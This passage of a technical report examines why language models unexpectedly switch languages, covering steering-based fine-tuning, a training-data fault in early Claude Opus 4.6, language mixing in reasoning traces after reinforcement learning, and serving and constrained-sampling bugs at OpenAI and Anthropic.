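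Across both training sets, SASFT cut the switch rate by more than half in 23 of 30 comparisons. Five of the seven weaker results were for Chinese. In Qwen3 8B, SASFT reduced the rate by only 31% with the larger training set and 26% with the smaller one. The language-consistency reward was less reliable. With the smaller training set, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of switching to Korean from 0.37% to 0.95%.

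Most scores on general benchmarks changed by less than three points. One exception was Gemma 2 9B, which scored 22.93 on a translation benchmark after training against switches to Russian on the larger set, compared with 30.51 after ordinary fine-tuning. Deng and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, strengthening the features of the correct language. It worked less well, and in Gemma 2 2B it slightly increased switches from Arabic to Chinese.

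These experiments show that developers can use language features to reduce switching in models of up to 9 billion parameters. Developers can apply SASFT without knowing why a particular model switches, so its success does not identify the cause. The most informative example for identifying a cause comes from a much more capable model.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 case

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a fault in versions of the model from earlier in training. In some settings, these versions replied in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English.

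One of these prompts was a distressed late-night message that mentioned vodka, and the model answered it in Russian. The switch did not depend on the word "vodka". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) read the activations token by token and found signs of Russian before that word appeared. When they replaced it with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

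The investigators then examined five transcripts, including this one, in which the model had switched languages, one each to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. They used a tool that describes activations in words and searched its descriptions for the names of languages. In each transcript, the name of the eventual reply's language appeared persistently in the descriptions long before the model wrote anything in that language. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

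Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected a fault in the fine-tuning data because the signs were persistent and often appeared before any plausible clue. They guessed that someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English but mistakenly left the responses in the original language. They later found training data that matched this guess.

Such pairs could produce the behaviour because fine-tuning on a translated prompt with a Russian response makes a Russian response to similar English prompts more likely. Most English prompts presumably had English responses, so the model could fit both groups only by distinguishing between them. To do so, it would have to use traces of the original Russian, such as slightly unidiomatic phrasing or subjects that Russian speakers raise more often. A new English message with similar traces would then get a Russian reply, even if its writer knew no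 Russian.

### How the model's activations were put into words

The tool in the system card was a kind of activation oracle, a language model that takes an activation as input and produces text about it. Earlier activation oracles answered specific questions, such as "What language is this text in?" Anthropic instead fine-tuned an early version of Opus 4.6 to write an open-ended description of 256 tokens. For one early word in the distressed message, the description included "broken English, likely translated from Russian".

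Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the method as a natural language autoencoder. It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives an activation h in place of an ordinary token and writes a description z. The activation reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction:

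L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when its description leads to a smaller reconstruction error. The researchers measure reconstruction quality by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always using the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. They first trained both parts on text summaries written by another Claude model, which produced scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

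The loss does not require the descriptions to be true, and many of their details are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer's description included a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input text and found that general themes were more often right than specific details. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

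The language readings in the Opus case are the more trustworthy kind because they concern a broad theme and recur over long stretches of text. It is harder to rule out that the verbalizer, itself a capable language model, may have added inferences that the activation does not contain. If it started from a version of Opus that had already learned from the malformed pairs, it might even be prone to the same mistake about Russian.

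A sparse autoencoder provides a partial check on the oracle because it applies a simple formula to the activation, which leaves less room for invented details. Anthropic found a feature for Russia that raises the scores of words such as "Russia" and "Moscow". This feature became active at the same early word where the oracle first mentioned Russian.

The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical to run it on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

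### How well the evidence supports the explanation

The sparse autoencoder, the champagne test and the training data all support the account of Opus 4.6. The training data is the strongest evidence, because the investigators predicted an unusual kind of error and then found it. But the descriptions in the system card and the later paper should probably count as one piece of evidence. Anthropic promised in the system card to explain later how it trained its oracle, and the natural language autoencoder closely matches the tool described there.

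The accounts differ in how firmly they link the data to the behaviour. Anthropic's post announcing the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), refers to "training data that caused this", while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write only that the data "corroborated" their hypothesis. Neither reports a training run without the malformed pairs, so no published evidence shows that removing them ended the behaviour. The system card attributes the switches to earlier versions of Opus 4.6, but those versions may have differed from the released model in many other ways.

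There is also no direct test of the activations. In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to change a planned rhyme on "rabbit" to one on "mouse", then converted the edit into a change in the activation. This altered the rhyme about half the time. They do not report using this method to remove "Russian" from the distressed message and see whether the reply returned to English.

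Like the Qwen team's averages, the five transcripts cover only cases that ended in a switch, so they do not show how often the model represented a user as a Russian speaker and still replied in English. The near-zero readings for other languages do show that the tool did not mention languages at random.

Despite these gaps, malformed training pairs are the best-supported explanation for the Opus switches. They are an ordinary kind of data error, and a developer can look for them by comparing the language of each prompt with the language of its response, without access to activations.

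### What a "degraded state" can mean

There is little internal evidence that a model has suffered a general loss of competence when it switches languages unexpectedly. Studies of naturally occurring switches found changes in how the models represented or selected a language. They did not measure whether the models were also reasoning worse at that moment, so a link remains possible. Researchers can cause a general loss of competence deliberately. When they switched off 1,000 neurons in Llama 3 8B, the model produced mostly gibberish.

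The phrase could also refer to a narrower fault, in which a model determines the content of an answer but produces it in the wrong language. What happens in the late layers of Llama 3 8B fits this description. The answer may be correct in every other respect, and translating it would restore most of its value.

In the Opus case, the model apparently turned content into language correctly. It held a coherent but mistaken belief about the user, if "belief" means information in the activations that shapes the output. A Russian reply would have been reasonable if the user had been a Russian speaker using a translator. The phrase "likely translated from Russian" suggests that the model may have been mistaken about the origin of the message as much as about its writer. Either way, the error came before the reply began, so fluent, relevant Russian is the expected result.

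Someone without access to the activations can still look for this kind of mistake with the champagne test, which needs only the original prompt. The tester replaces the word that seems to have caused the switch, sends the new prompt several times, and compares its switch rate with the original's. If the model keeps replying in the same foreign language, that word was not necessary for the switch, and the cause may lie in subtler features of the prompt or in the model's training.

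## Why reasoning traces mix languages after reinforcement learning

The switches in Claude Opus 4.6 probably came from an error in the training data, but reasoning traces can also mix languages without one. The usual explanation is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The evidence mostly supports this explanation, but researchers disagree about whether the mixing improves the reasoning.

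### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and o1

The best-documented early case is R1-Zero, an experimental model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the company applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only learned to predict text, without first showing it worked solutions. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces also became hard to read, and some combined English and Chinese. DeepSeek attributed the mixing to the base model's training on text in several languages, especially those two.

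Also in January 2025, users of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 noticed similar language switching. Jacobs, in *OpenAI's newest AI model is switching languages to Chinese and others*, described reasoning that began in English, moved into Chinese, Persian or another language, and led to an English answer. The switching occurred on tasks from simple counting to complex problems. Gizmodo quoted a user who said that none of the five or more messages in the conversation had contained Chinese.

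Observers offered several explanations for why OpenAI's o1 sometimes reasoned in Chinese. Ted Xiao, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suspected the influence of Chinese companies that supply AI labs with expert-written reasoning data. Clément Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, pointed to the amount of Chinese in training data generally. Matthew Guzdial, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, argued that a model does not treat languages as separate because it processes them all as text. Tiezhen Wang, an engineer at Hugging Face, compared the switches to a bilingual person's habits, such as doing arithmetic in Chinese because each digit is a single syllable. Slashdot's *OpenAI's AI Reasoning Model 'Thinks' In Chinese Sometimes* (2025) also quoted Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI, who cautioned that outsiders could not confirm any such explanation because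 o1 is so opaque.

Soldaini's objection still holds for o1, since OpenAI showed users only a summary of each trace. But R1-Zero weakens Xiao's theory. It mixed languages even though DeepSeek had given it no human-written reasoning to imitate, so language mixing does not require Chinese data suppliers, and they also would not explain the switches into Persian.

### Chinese text as a clue to a model's origin

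Later in 2025, some people treated Chinese reasoning as evidence of a model's origin. In October, Cursor released its own coding model, Composer, and Cognition, another American company, released SWE-1.5 for its Windsurf code editor. According to KrASIA's *Coding tools Cursor and Windsurf found using Chinese AI in latest releases*, developers in several countries began seeing Chinese text in code that Cursor generated. Many concluded that both companies had built on Chinese models.

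Neither Cursor nor Cognition identified its base model at launch. The software developer Simon Willison noted at the time that a Cursor researcher gave evasive answers to direct questions. Cognition said only that it started from a "leading open-source base model", a description Willison found uninformative in *Introducing SWE-1.5*.

The Chinese text alone is weak evidence of a Chinese base model. o1 also produced Chinese, and nobody has shown that it had a Chinese base. Chinese models also don't usually reason in Chinese when the prompt is in English. Li and colleagues gave eight models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families 500 mathematics problems in English. Seven mixed in Chinese on fewer than 1% of the problems, and the exception was a base model that tended to ramble.

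Recode China AI's *Chinese Open-Source LLMs Are Winning Silicon Valley* reported two further clues. One observer found that Composer used the same tokenizer (the software that divides text into tokens) as DeepSeek's models. This is better evidence than the Chinese text because a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens is very unlikely to match by chance. But a company can reuse a public tokenizer without using its original model. A developer also reportedly got SWE-1.5 to produce a statement that it was built on GLM, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Such statements are unreliable because a model may repeat a name that was common in its training data.

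Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush confirmed that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership in an announcement reproduced by Willison (2026). Composer 2's origin makes it more plausible that the first Composer also had a Chinese base model, but does not establish it. Cursor also trained Composer 2 with large-scale reinforcement learning, which can lead to language mixing whatever the base model.

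### Why the reward permits mixing

R1-Zero's reward had two parts of equal weight. One depended on whether the final answer was correct, and the other on whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. Neither depended on the language of the reasoning.

DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same question. For each question, R1-Zero produced 16 responses. The algorithm gave response i an advantage:

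Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for that response, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Training then makes every token in a response more likely if the response's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a group has four responses, two correct and two wrong, and one of the correct ones contains Chinese words. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The Chinese words get the same boost as the algebra around them. The algorithm cannot identify which tokens led to the right answer, so anything that tends to accompany correct answers becomes more common, whether or not it contributed to them.

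GRPO does restrain the model's language by penalizing it when its probabilities move away from those of a reference model. For R1-Zero, the penalty's weight was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. A gradual change in language could therefore become part of the reference.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, put the argument in mathematical form. For a prompt x, a trace z and an answer y, the expected reward depends only on the probability of the correct answer:

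π(y | x) = Σ_z π(y | x, z) π(z | x)

The sum runs over all possible traces, so two models with very different traces can earn the same reward. Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between human language and the model's output. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. They prove that a model can drift without limit while its expected reward never falls. Supervised fine-tuning limits drift because its example responses include the trace.

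This proof shows what RLVR permits, but not what it causes. Its definition of a training run also leaves out the penalty for moving away from a reference model, so real training has less freedom than the proof assumes. The result may not apply to language mixing at all. Sullivan and Koller note that bilingual people also mix languages, which makes it unclear how far mixing counts as drift from human language.

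They also prove that any limit on drift limits the highest reward a model can reach. The drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers. A model that becomes more certain of the right answer than people are has drifted by this definition, even if its traces are in perfect English. The theorem therefore doesn't show that forcing a model to reason in one language must reduce its accuracy, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

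### The language-consistency reward

DeepSeek tried to remove the mixing from R1, the model it developed after R1-Zero. The company first fine-tuned it on thousands of readable examples, then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

R_language = (number of words in the target language) / (number of words in the trace)

DeepSeek added this fraction directly to the other rewards. If the mixed response in the group of four above is 90% English and the other three are entirely English, the totals become 1.9, 2, 1 and 1, and the advantages become about +0.89, +1.10, −1.00 and −1.00. The mixed response still gets a strong boost because its answer is correct.

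The result is different if all four answers are correct. Without the language reward, every response has the same total, so the model learns nothing from the group. With it, the totals are 1.9, 2, 2 and 2, and the mixed response has an advantage of −1.73. When nothing else separates the responses, dividing by the standard deviation turns a small difference in the language reward into a strong signal. The reward should therefore suppress mixing most on questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and least on those it gets right only some of the time.

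To measure the reward's effect on accuracy, DeepSeek-AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The share of text in the target language fell steadily during training without the reward but remained stable with it. With the reward, accuracy was comparable in mathematics and slightly lower in coding. This loss was small and appeared on only one of two benchmarks, in a model far smaller than R1, but later papers often cite the result as evidence that mixing helps reasoning.

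### Is reinforcement learning really the cause?

Li and colleagues looked for the training stage at which mixing appears. They gave models from two families the 500 problems in the MATH500 benchmark, in both Chinese and English, and generated responses by always taking the most probable next token. The table shows how often the responses switched between the two languages.

| Model | Training | Chinese prompts: problems with a switch | Chinese prompts: switches per problem | English prompts: problems with a switch |
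|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Text prediction only | 14.8% | 1.98 | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 7.22 | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR, newer version | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Text prediction only | 32.2% | 9.95 | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.4% |
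| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR without a language reward | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR with a language reward | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.0% |

In the Qwen family, fine-tuning and human feedback reduced language mixing, probably because people write and prefer answers in one language. But the models trained with RLVR mixed languages far more. Even in QwQ-32B-Preview, only 4.28% of the tokens in responses to Chinese prompts were in English, so most of the mixing consisted of short insertions.

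The DeepSeek results fit this account less well. R1-Zero is the purest example of RLVR in the table, yet it mixed languages only slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3 and much less often than R1, even though R1 was trained with a reward against mixing. Li and colleagues suggest that always choosing the most probable token may have hidden R1-Zero's mixing. They also note that the models differ in more than one stage of training, and they call their conclusion preliminary.

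A model can also learn to mix languages without undergoing reinforcement learning itself. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on 800,000 examples, a process called distillation. Two of these models switched languages on 23.6% and 21.2% of the Chinese problems, almost as often as R1.

Li and colleagues examined successive versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model during RLVR. The share of its responses to English problems that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 100% after 1,800 steps. At the start, mixed responses scored 0.438 on average, compared with 0.281 for those in one language. GRPO would reinforce mixing given this difference in scores.

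This experiment is small, as all the published percentages fit a sample of 64 responses per version. By step 1,200, single-language responses scored higher than mixed ones (0.611 against 0.555), but only about nine single-language responses remained. The comparison also seems to pool all the problems, so where mixed responses did score higher, it may be partly because they came more often from easier problems.

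The most direct evidence comes from Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*. They trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Base, on the same problems in English, Chinese or German, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They then tested it on mathematics problems in several languages and recorded how often the main language of the response matched the question's.

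Before training, the model answered German questions in German 94.5% of the time. The figure was 99.1% after fine-tuning on German solutions and 0.0% after reinforcement learning on German questions. The model trained with reinforcement learning on German questions worked mostly in English, with occasional German nouns, as in "Calculate the revenue from Kekse". Reinforcement learning on Chinese questions likewise reduced the share of answers in Chinese from 91.4% to 0.0%. After reinforcement learning on English questions, the model still answered German questions in German 96.2% of the time.

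The model's accuracy may explain why. Before training, it was right 49.1% of the time on these problems in English, 38.9% in Chinese and 16.3% in German. A few of its responses to German questions were in other languages, and the English ones were presumably correct more often. Training would then have reinforced the English responses until German disappeared. English questions did not favor a switch because the model already answered them in its best language. Reinforcement learning caused the change here, but the direction depended on which language the base model reasoned in best.

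### Does mixing help a model reason?

Li and colleagues tested this on QwQ-32B-Preview by blocking all tokens in the unwanted language at each generation step, so the model could not mix languages. With Chinese prompts, this lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 5.6 percentage points, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0017).

The opposite happened on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese university entrance examination. The model did better when restricted to Chinese. Li and colleagues attribute this to its greater strength in Chinese on such problems, which would have appeared mainly in Chinese in its training data. It still switched to English out of habit.

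Other studies also disagree about whether mixing helps reasoning. Li and colleagues cite Xie and colleagues (2025), who concluded from a smaller model's performance on logic puzzles that mixing harms reasoning. *x1* (2026), which describes a model that adapts its reasoning language to the problem, offers slight evidence that mixing helps. On one mathematics benchmark, the model's net benefit over the model it was based on was 0.26% for problems with more mixing and 0.21% for problems with less. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.85% and 0.11%. These are correlations, and the difference on the first benchmark is tiny.

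#### Whether the restriction itself does the damage

Li and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the loss on MATH500. Forbidding tokens may harm a model's reasoning whatever the language, so accuracy could fall even if English had no advantage. Suppose that, in the middle of a Chinese sentence, a model gives "undefined" a probability of 0.9 and the most likely Chinese alternative 0.06. The restriction forces the model to use a word to which it gave a low probability. The next token then depends on text that the model would rarely have written without the restriction, and the error may grow over a long trace.

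A good control would forbid equally probable tokens in the same language and measure how much accuracy falls. Li and colleagues did not run this control, but other results help narrow down the answer.

Restricting the tokens does not always lower accuracy, as Gaokao Cloze shows. Wang and colleagues found a similar result in a larger study of language mixing across 15 languages. Accuracy improved notably when they forced reasoning models to use only Latin letters or only Chinese characters. The benefit of using a strong language can therefore outweigh any harm from the restriction. These results do not rule out harm, because the change in accuracy combines both effects.

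Huang and colleagues instructed the model they had trained on Chinese questions to reason in the language of each question, without forbidding any tokens. It almost always complied on Chinese and German questions, but its average accuracy across six languages fell from 61.3% to 53.7%. Given the same instruction, the German-trained model still never answered German questions in German, and its accuracy barely changed, from 61.4% to 60.5%.

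They also trained models with a reward for consistency, which counted for half of the total. This lowered the German-trained model's accuracy to 52.0%. To check whether accuracy fell only because correct answers now counted for less, they gave the same weight to a reward for not using the question's language, and accuracy was 60.0%. Most of the loss therefore came from the language itself.

Huang and colleagues have good evidence that a small model reasons worse when it has to use a language it is weak in. But they tested the effect of a whole response's main language, and the model benefited mostly from reasoning in English. Their test does not show that alternating between two languages is better than using the stronger one throughout.

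DeepSeek's experiment addresses that question more directly, because the model learned to keep to one language during training instead of having tokens blocked afterwards. Its accuracy in mathematics was about the same. This suggests that part of the 5.6-point loss in QwQ-32B-Preview came from the sudden restriction, but the two experiments used different models and nobody has measured how large that part is.

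#### What individual switches contribute

Li and colleagues also tested individual language switches. They picked points where QwQ-32B-Preview had switched, and others where either language was likely to come next. At each point they prevented or forced a switch, then let the model finish. They called a switch helpful if the model answered correctly only with it, harmful if only without it, and neutral if it made no difference.

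On MATH500, about 80% of 11,986 switches were neutral, 11% were helpful and 9% were harmful. On Gaokao Cloze, 76% of 2,670 were neutral, 14% were helpful and 10% were harmful. These results are hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' conclusion that mixing is a "deliberate strategy". Any small change early in a long trace can alter the final answer, so even meaningless changes would help in some cases and harm in others. Helpful switches may really be slightly more common than harmful ones, but the difference is much smaller than the main result suggests.

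Some switches have plausible local benefits. The model often used an English word in a Chinese sentence where the English was more precise or took fewer tokens. For example, "undefined" is one token, while two Chinese equivalents take two tokens each. The model also used English for technical terms, such as "Pythagorean identity", and for set phrases, such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer". It sometimes switched entirely to English when it was stuck, usually on harder problems, but often still failed to solve them.

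If some switches help and others hurt, a model might improve by keeping only the helpful ones. Li and colleagues trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict the effect of a possible switch. Its inputs are the model's activations at that point, whether the switch is natural, its direction, and how evenly the model's probability is divided between Chinese and English. During generation, the probe blocks switches predicted to be harmful and forces those predicted to be helpful.

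The probe raised accuracy by an average of 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 points on Gaokao Cloze. The Gaokao Cloze gain amounts to less than one additional correct answer per test, because each test used about a fifth of the 118 problems. The researchers also scored the probe by how often its interventions were right, minus how often they were wrong. On Gaokao Cloze, this score was 0.00014, with a standard deviation of 0.0040 across five tests. The probe was barely better than chance at picking switches on that benchmark, so the gain in accuracy may be noise.

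#### Which kinds of mixing accompany correct answers

Lin and Jurgens approached the question from the other direction, by comparing the features of mixed traces with the correctness of their answers. Their classification of switches by function, form and coherence, described earlier, let them separate things that a simple count of switches combines. For density, they used the probability that the next token is in a different language from the current one. If S(i, i+1) is 1 when two neighbouring tokens differ in language and 0 otherwise, then for n tokens:

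I-Index = Σ S(i, i+1) / (n − 1)

A trace that alternates between English and Chinese at every word has an I-Index of 1, while a long trace that is half English and then half Chinese has a very low I-Index, even though it uses both languages equally.

In a collection of about 7,000 traces, the density of language mixing had no significant relationship with correctness. Traces that used foreign words with the right meaning were more often correct. Traces that read more fluently were less often correct; a fluent sentence can still contain the wrong term.

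They then fine-tuned three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters in seven languages, including Swahili, Hindi and Yoruba, and analysed 80,532 responses. Responses with reasoning mainly in English had about 1.5 times the odds of being correct as those with reasoning mainly in the language of the prompt. Responses were also more likely to be correct if they used accurate terms and balanced the languages more evenly, and less likely if they switched often. These are correlations, even after adjusting for differences between models and questions. When a model has trouble with a question, it may both switch more and answer wrongly.

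Lin and Jurgens tried six kinds of fine-tuning data. Examples of good mixed-language reasoning from a stronger model had almost no effect on how the models switched languages, and nor did examples in English or in the language of the prompt. The most effective data contained only ordinary sentences and their English translations, with no reasoning. After this training, the models used more accurate terms and switched less densely. Accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points in the four languages with the least training data (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 3.11).

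This fits the finding that many switches in reasoning translate part of the prompt, since better translation makes those switches more accurate. It also suggests that the benefit comes more from moving a problem into a language the model handles well than from mixing languages.

#### Strategy, by-product or loose training

These studies suggest that the explanation depends on the kind of switch. Switching from a weak language to a strong one is useful, and reinforcement learning can select for it very effectively. It is a strategy only in the sense that training rewarded it, since no experiment shows that a model plans it. Inserting words from one strong language into another is mostly a harmless by-product. A few insertions may help by supplying a more precise term, and about as many seem to do damage.

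Loose training is compatible with these explanations. Both kinds of switch become common because the reward barely constrains the language of the trace. DeepSeek's experiment shows that a developer can restrict the language with little loss in performance, at least in languages the model already knows well. A mixed trace is therefore evidence that training did not fully control the language, but not that the model reasons badly.

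### How to recognise this kind of switch

A switch that comes from reinforcement learning normally stays on topic. The foreign words continue the argument, name a mathematical object or repeat part of the question, and the trace still makes sense from step to step when translated. The language is usually one in which the model reasons well, most often English or Chinese, though the o1 reports also mention Persian. The switch usually occurs in the reasoning, but it can also appear in the final answer, as in Huang and colleagues' study, where the German-trained model wrote its whole response mainly in English.

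Language mixing caused by reinforcement learning should also recur, because the model has learned a general habit. A tester who can see the traces can send the same prompt many times and count how many responses mix languages. If a model mixes languages in 77% of its responses to a prompt, about 15 of 20 repeats should show it. But if the rate is 0.6%, as it was across English problems for QwQ-32B-Preview, 20 repeats have an 89% chance of showing no mixing. A switch that fails to recur is therefore informative only if the model often mixes languages on similar prompts. Otherwise, the tester needs hundreds of repeats, or traces from many comparable prompts.

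Reinforcement learning is a less likely explanation if a model mixes languages as often in trivial requests as in difficult ones, or if the foreign text has nothing to do with the problem. Wang and colleagues compared seven levels of difficulty and 18 subjects, and found more mixing on harder questions and in science and mathematics. Longer traces give a model more chances to switch, which could explain this pattern by itself, but Li and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview also switched slightly more often per token in longer responses to Chinese prompts, and that harder problems led to longer responses.

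## Switches caused by serving, decoding and tool-call faults

Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters, so any language mixing it causes lasts until the developer retrains the model. A fault in the software that runs the model can begin with one update and end with the next, without any change to the parameters.

### How software corrupts a sound model's output

The software around a model sends each request to a server, runs the model's arithmetic on specialised chips, picks a token from the resulting probabilities, and adds it to the text that the model reads next. An error in any of these steps can produce text in an unexpected language.

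Products that let a model use tools often add another step. To edit a file or look up a booking, the model writes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments, usually in a strict notation called JSON. One misplaced character can make the call unusable. To prevent this, the software can use constrained sampling, in which it works out at each step which tokens the format allows and forbids the rest. If mᵢ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a forbidden one, token i gets a new probability:

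p′ᵢ = mᵢpᵢ / Σⱼ mⱼpⱼ

The division rescales the remaining probabilities, as in nucleus sampling. If the mask wrongly forbids the tokens that the model favours, this inflates the probabilities of unlikely ones. Suppose that the text so far is "The function returns a" and that there are four candidates:

| Next token | Model's probability | Normal nucleus sampling (p = 0.9) | After a mask wrongly removes the top two |
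|---|---|---|---|
| list | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0 |
| value | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 값 (Korean for "value") | 0.03 | 0 | 0.60 |
| dict | 0.02 | 0 | 0.40 |

The model gave the Korean word a low probability, and normal sampling would have excluded it. With the faulty mask, sampling would pick it 60% of the time, and greedy decoding would pick it every time. These numbers are illustrative, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the token probabilities behind the incidents described below.

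One wrong token can corrupt the rest of an answer. In *Function calls consistently produce garbage in parameters*, a developer on OpenAI's forum reports that the same misplaced closing bracket always appeared just before the output of a tool call broke down. A reply in the thread points out that the model cannot go back and try again, so one stray Korean word can lead to more Korean.

The token sequence can also be wrong when the text looks right. A vocabulary might contain "returns" as one token and also "return" and "s" as two. If a constraint forces the two-token version and that version was rare in the training data, the text looks normal, but the model has to continue from an unfamiliar sequence. Its predictions are less reliable on such out-of-distribution input.

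### Faults in token selection at OpenAI and Anthropic

In an early public example, ChatGPT began to write nonsense on 20 February 2024. PopSci's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) quotes the phrase "submarine-else que quesieras que dove in-toe", which mixes misspelt Spanish into English. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traced the problem to an optimisation that introduced a bug in the step where the model picks token numbers. The low-level programs that do the arithmetic returned incorrect results on certain configurations of graphics chips. OpenAI identified the issue seven minutes after it announced an investigation, and ChatGPT was working normally again the next morning.

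Anthropic took much longer to find a subtler fault in 2025. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September:

| Fault | Models affected | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From 5 August; fix began on 4 September | Poorer answers |
| Output corruption | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25–28 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; syntax errors in code |
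| Output corruption | Sonnet 4 | 25 August–2 September | The same |
| Faulty selection of the likeliest tokens | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From late August; rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | The likeliest token sometimes vanished from the candidates |

The foreign characters came from the second fault. On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its servers that run on TPUs, chips designed by Google. A feature meant to speed up generation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. In Anthropic's example, a user asks a question in English and sees สวัสดี, Thai for "hello", in the middle of the answer. Customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service did not have this problem.

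Anthropic reported that 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted in the worst hour. It gave no rate for the corrupted output, so the 16% does not measure how often users saw Thai or Chinese.

The third fault is the closest published parallel to the mask in the example above. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the problem, and engineers removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. Anthropic does not link this bug to foreign characters, though a sampler that drops the most probable token could plausibly produce them.

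#### Why evaluations missed the corruption

Before a full release, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers make spot checks, and deployed each change to a small group first. These steps did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A correct solution with a Thai greeting in the middle would still get full marks on a benchmark that scores only the final answer.

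Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports did not point to a single cause. A routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers then increased the number of misrouted requests. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that change.

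Anthropic rolled back the faulty configuration on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Such a test can simply check which writing systems appear in the output. If English prompts produce Thai letters only on the new configuration, the test will detect the difference without judging the quality of the answers.

Anthropic also promised more sensitive quality evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), thought this put too much weight on evaluations. He noted that Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only printed its results, whereas a proper unit test would run automatically and fail when the result was wrong. His criticism is convincing for the compiler bug because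 the right answer is known exactly. A unit test can check whether a function returns the largest of a list of numbers, even though the model's prose varies.

### The Codex fault of October 2025

The Korean ending described at the start of the report came from a different kind of error. OpenAI's Codex team spent a week investigating complaints that the coding agent was getting worse. Tibo reports that the team found a subtle bug in its version of constrained sampling, which made the token sequence out-of-distribution for the model. The team later confirmed that the bug could explain reports of answers changing language mid-sentence. It estimated that the bug had affected less than 0.25% of sessions and planned to release a fix within days.

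OpenAI did not say which tokens the constraint had wrongly forced or forbidden. A bad mask at a single step could have put a Korean token into the answer, as in the example above. Splitting an English word into unusual tokens could also have made Korean more probable at a later step.

The Korean text is fluent and on topic. It spells the names in the code correctly and states the right practical conclusion from the English sentences before it. The model therefore seems to have stayed on task and changed only the language.

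That makes a serving fault harder to recognise from the text alone. ChatGPT's output in 2024 was obviously broken, and a Thai greeting in an English answer looks like an accident. The Codex answer looks more like the purposeful language mixing that reinforcement learning can produce. But the switch appeared in the final answer to the user, where a habit learned in reasoning traces is less common.

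The low rate also helps explain why OpenAI had seen no immediate evidence of a problem in its main product metrics. At the upper limit of 0.25%, an evaluation with 500 tasks would include about one affected run. If the Korean advice in that run was correct, the resulting code might pass even a careful test.

### Gambling phrases in failed tool calls

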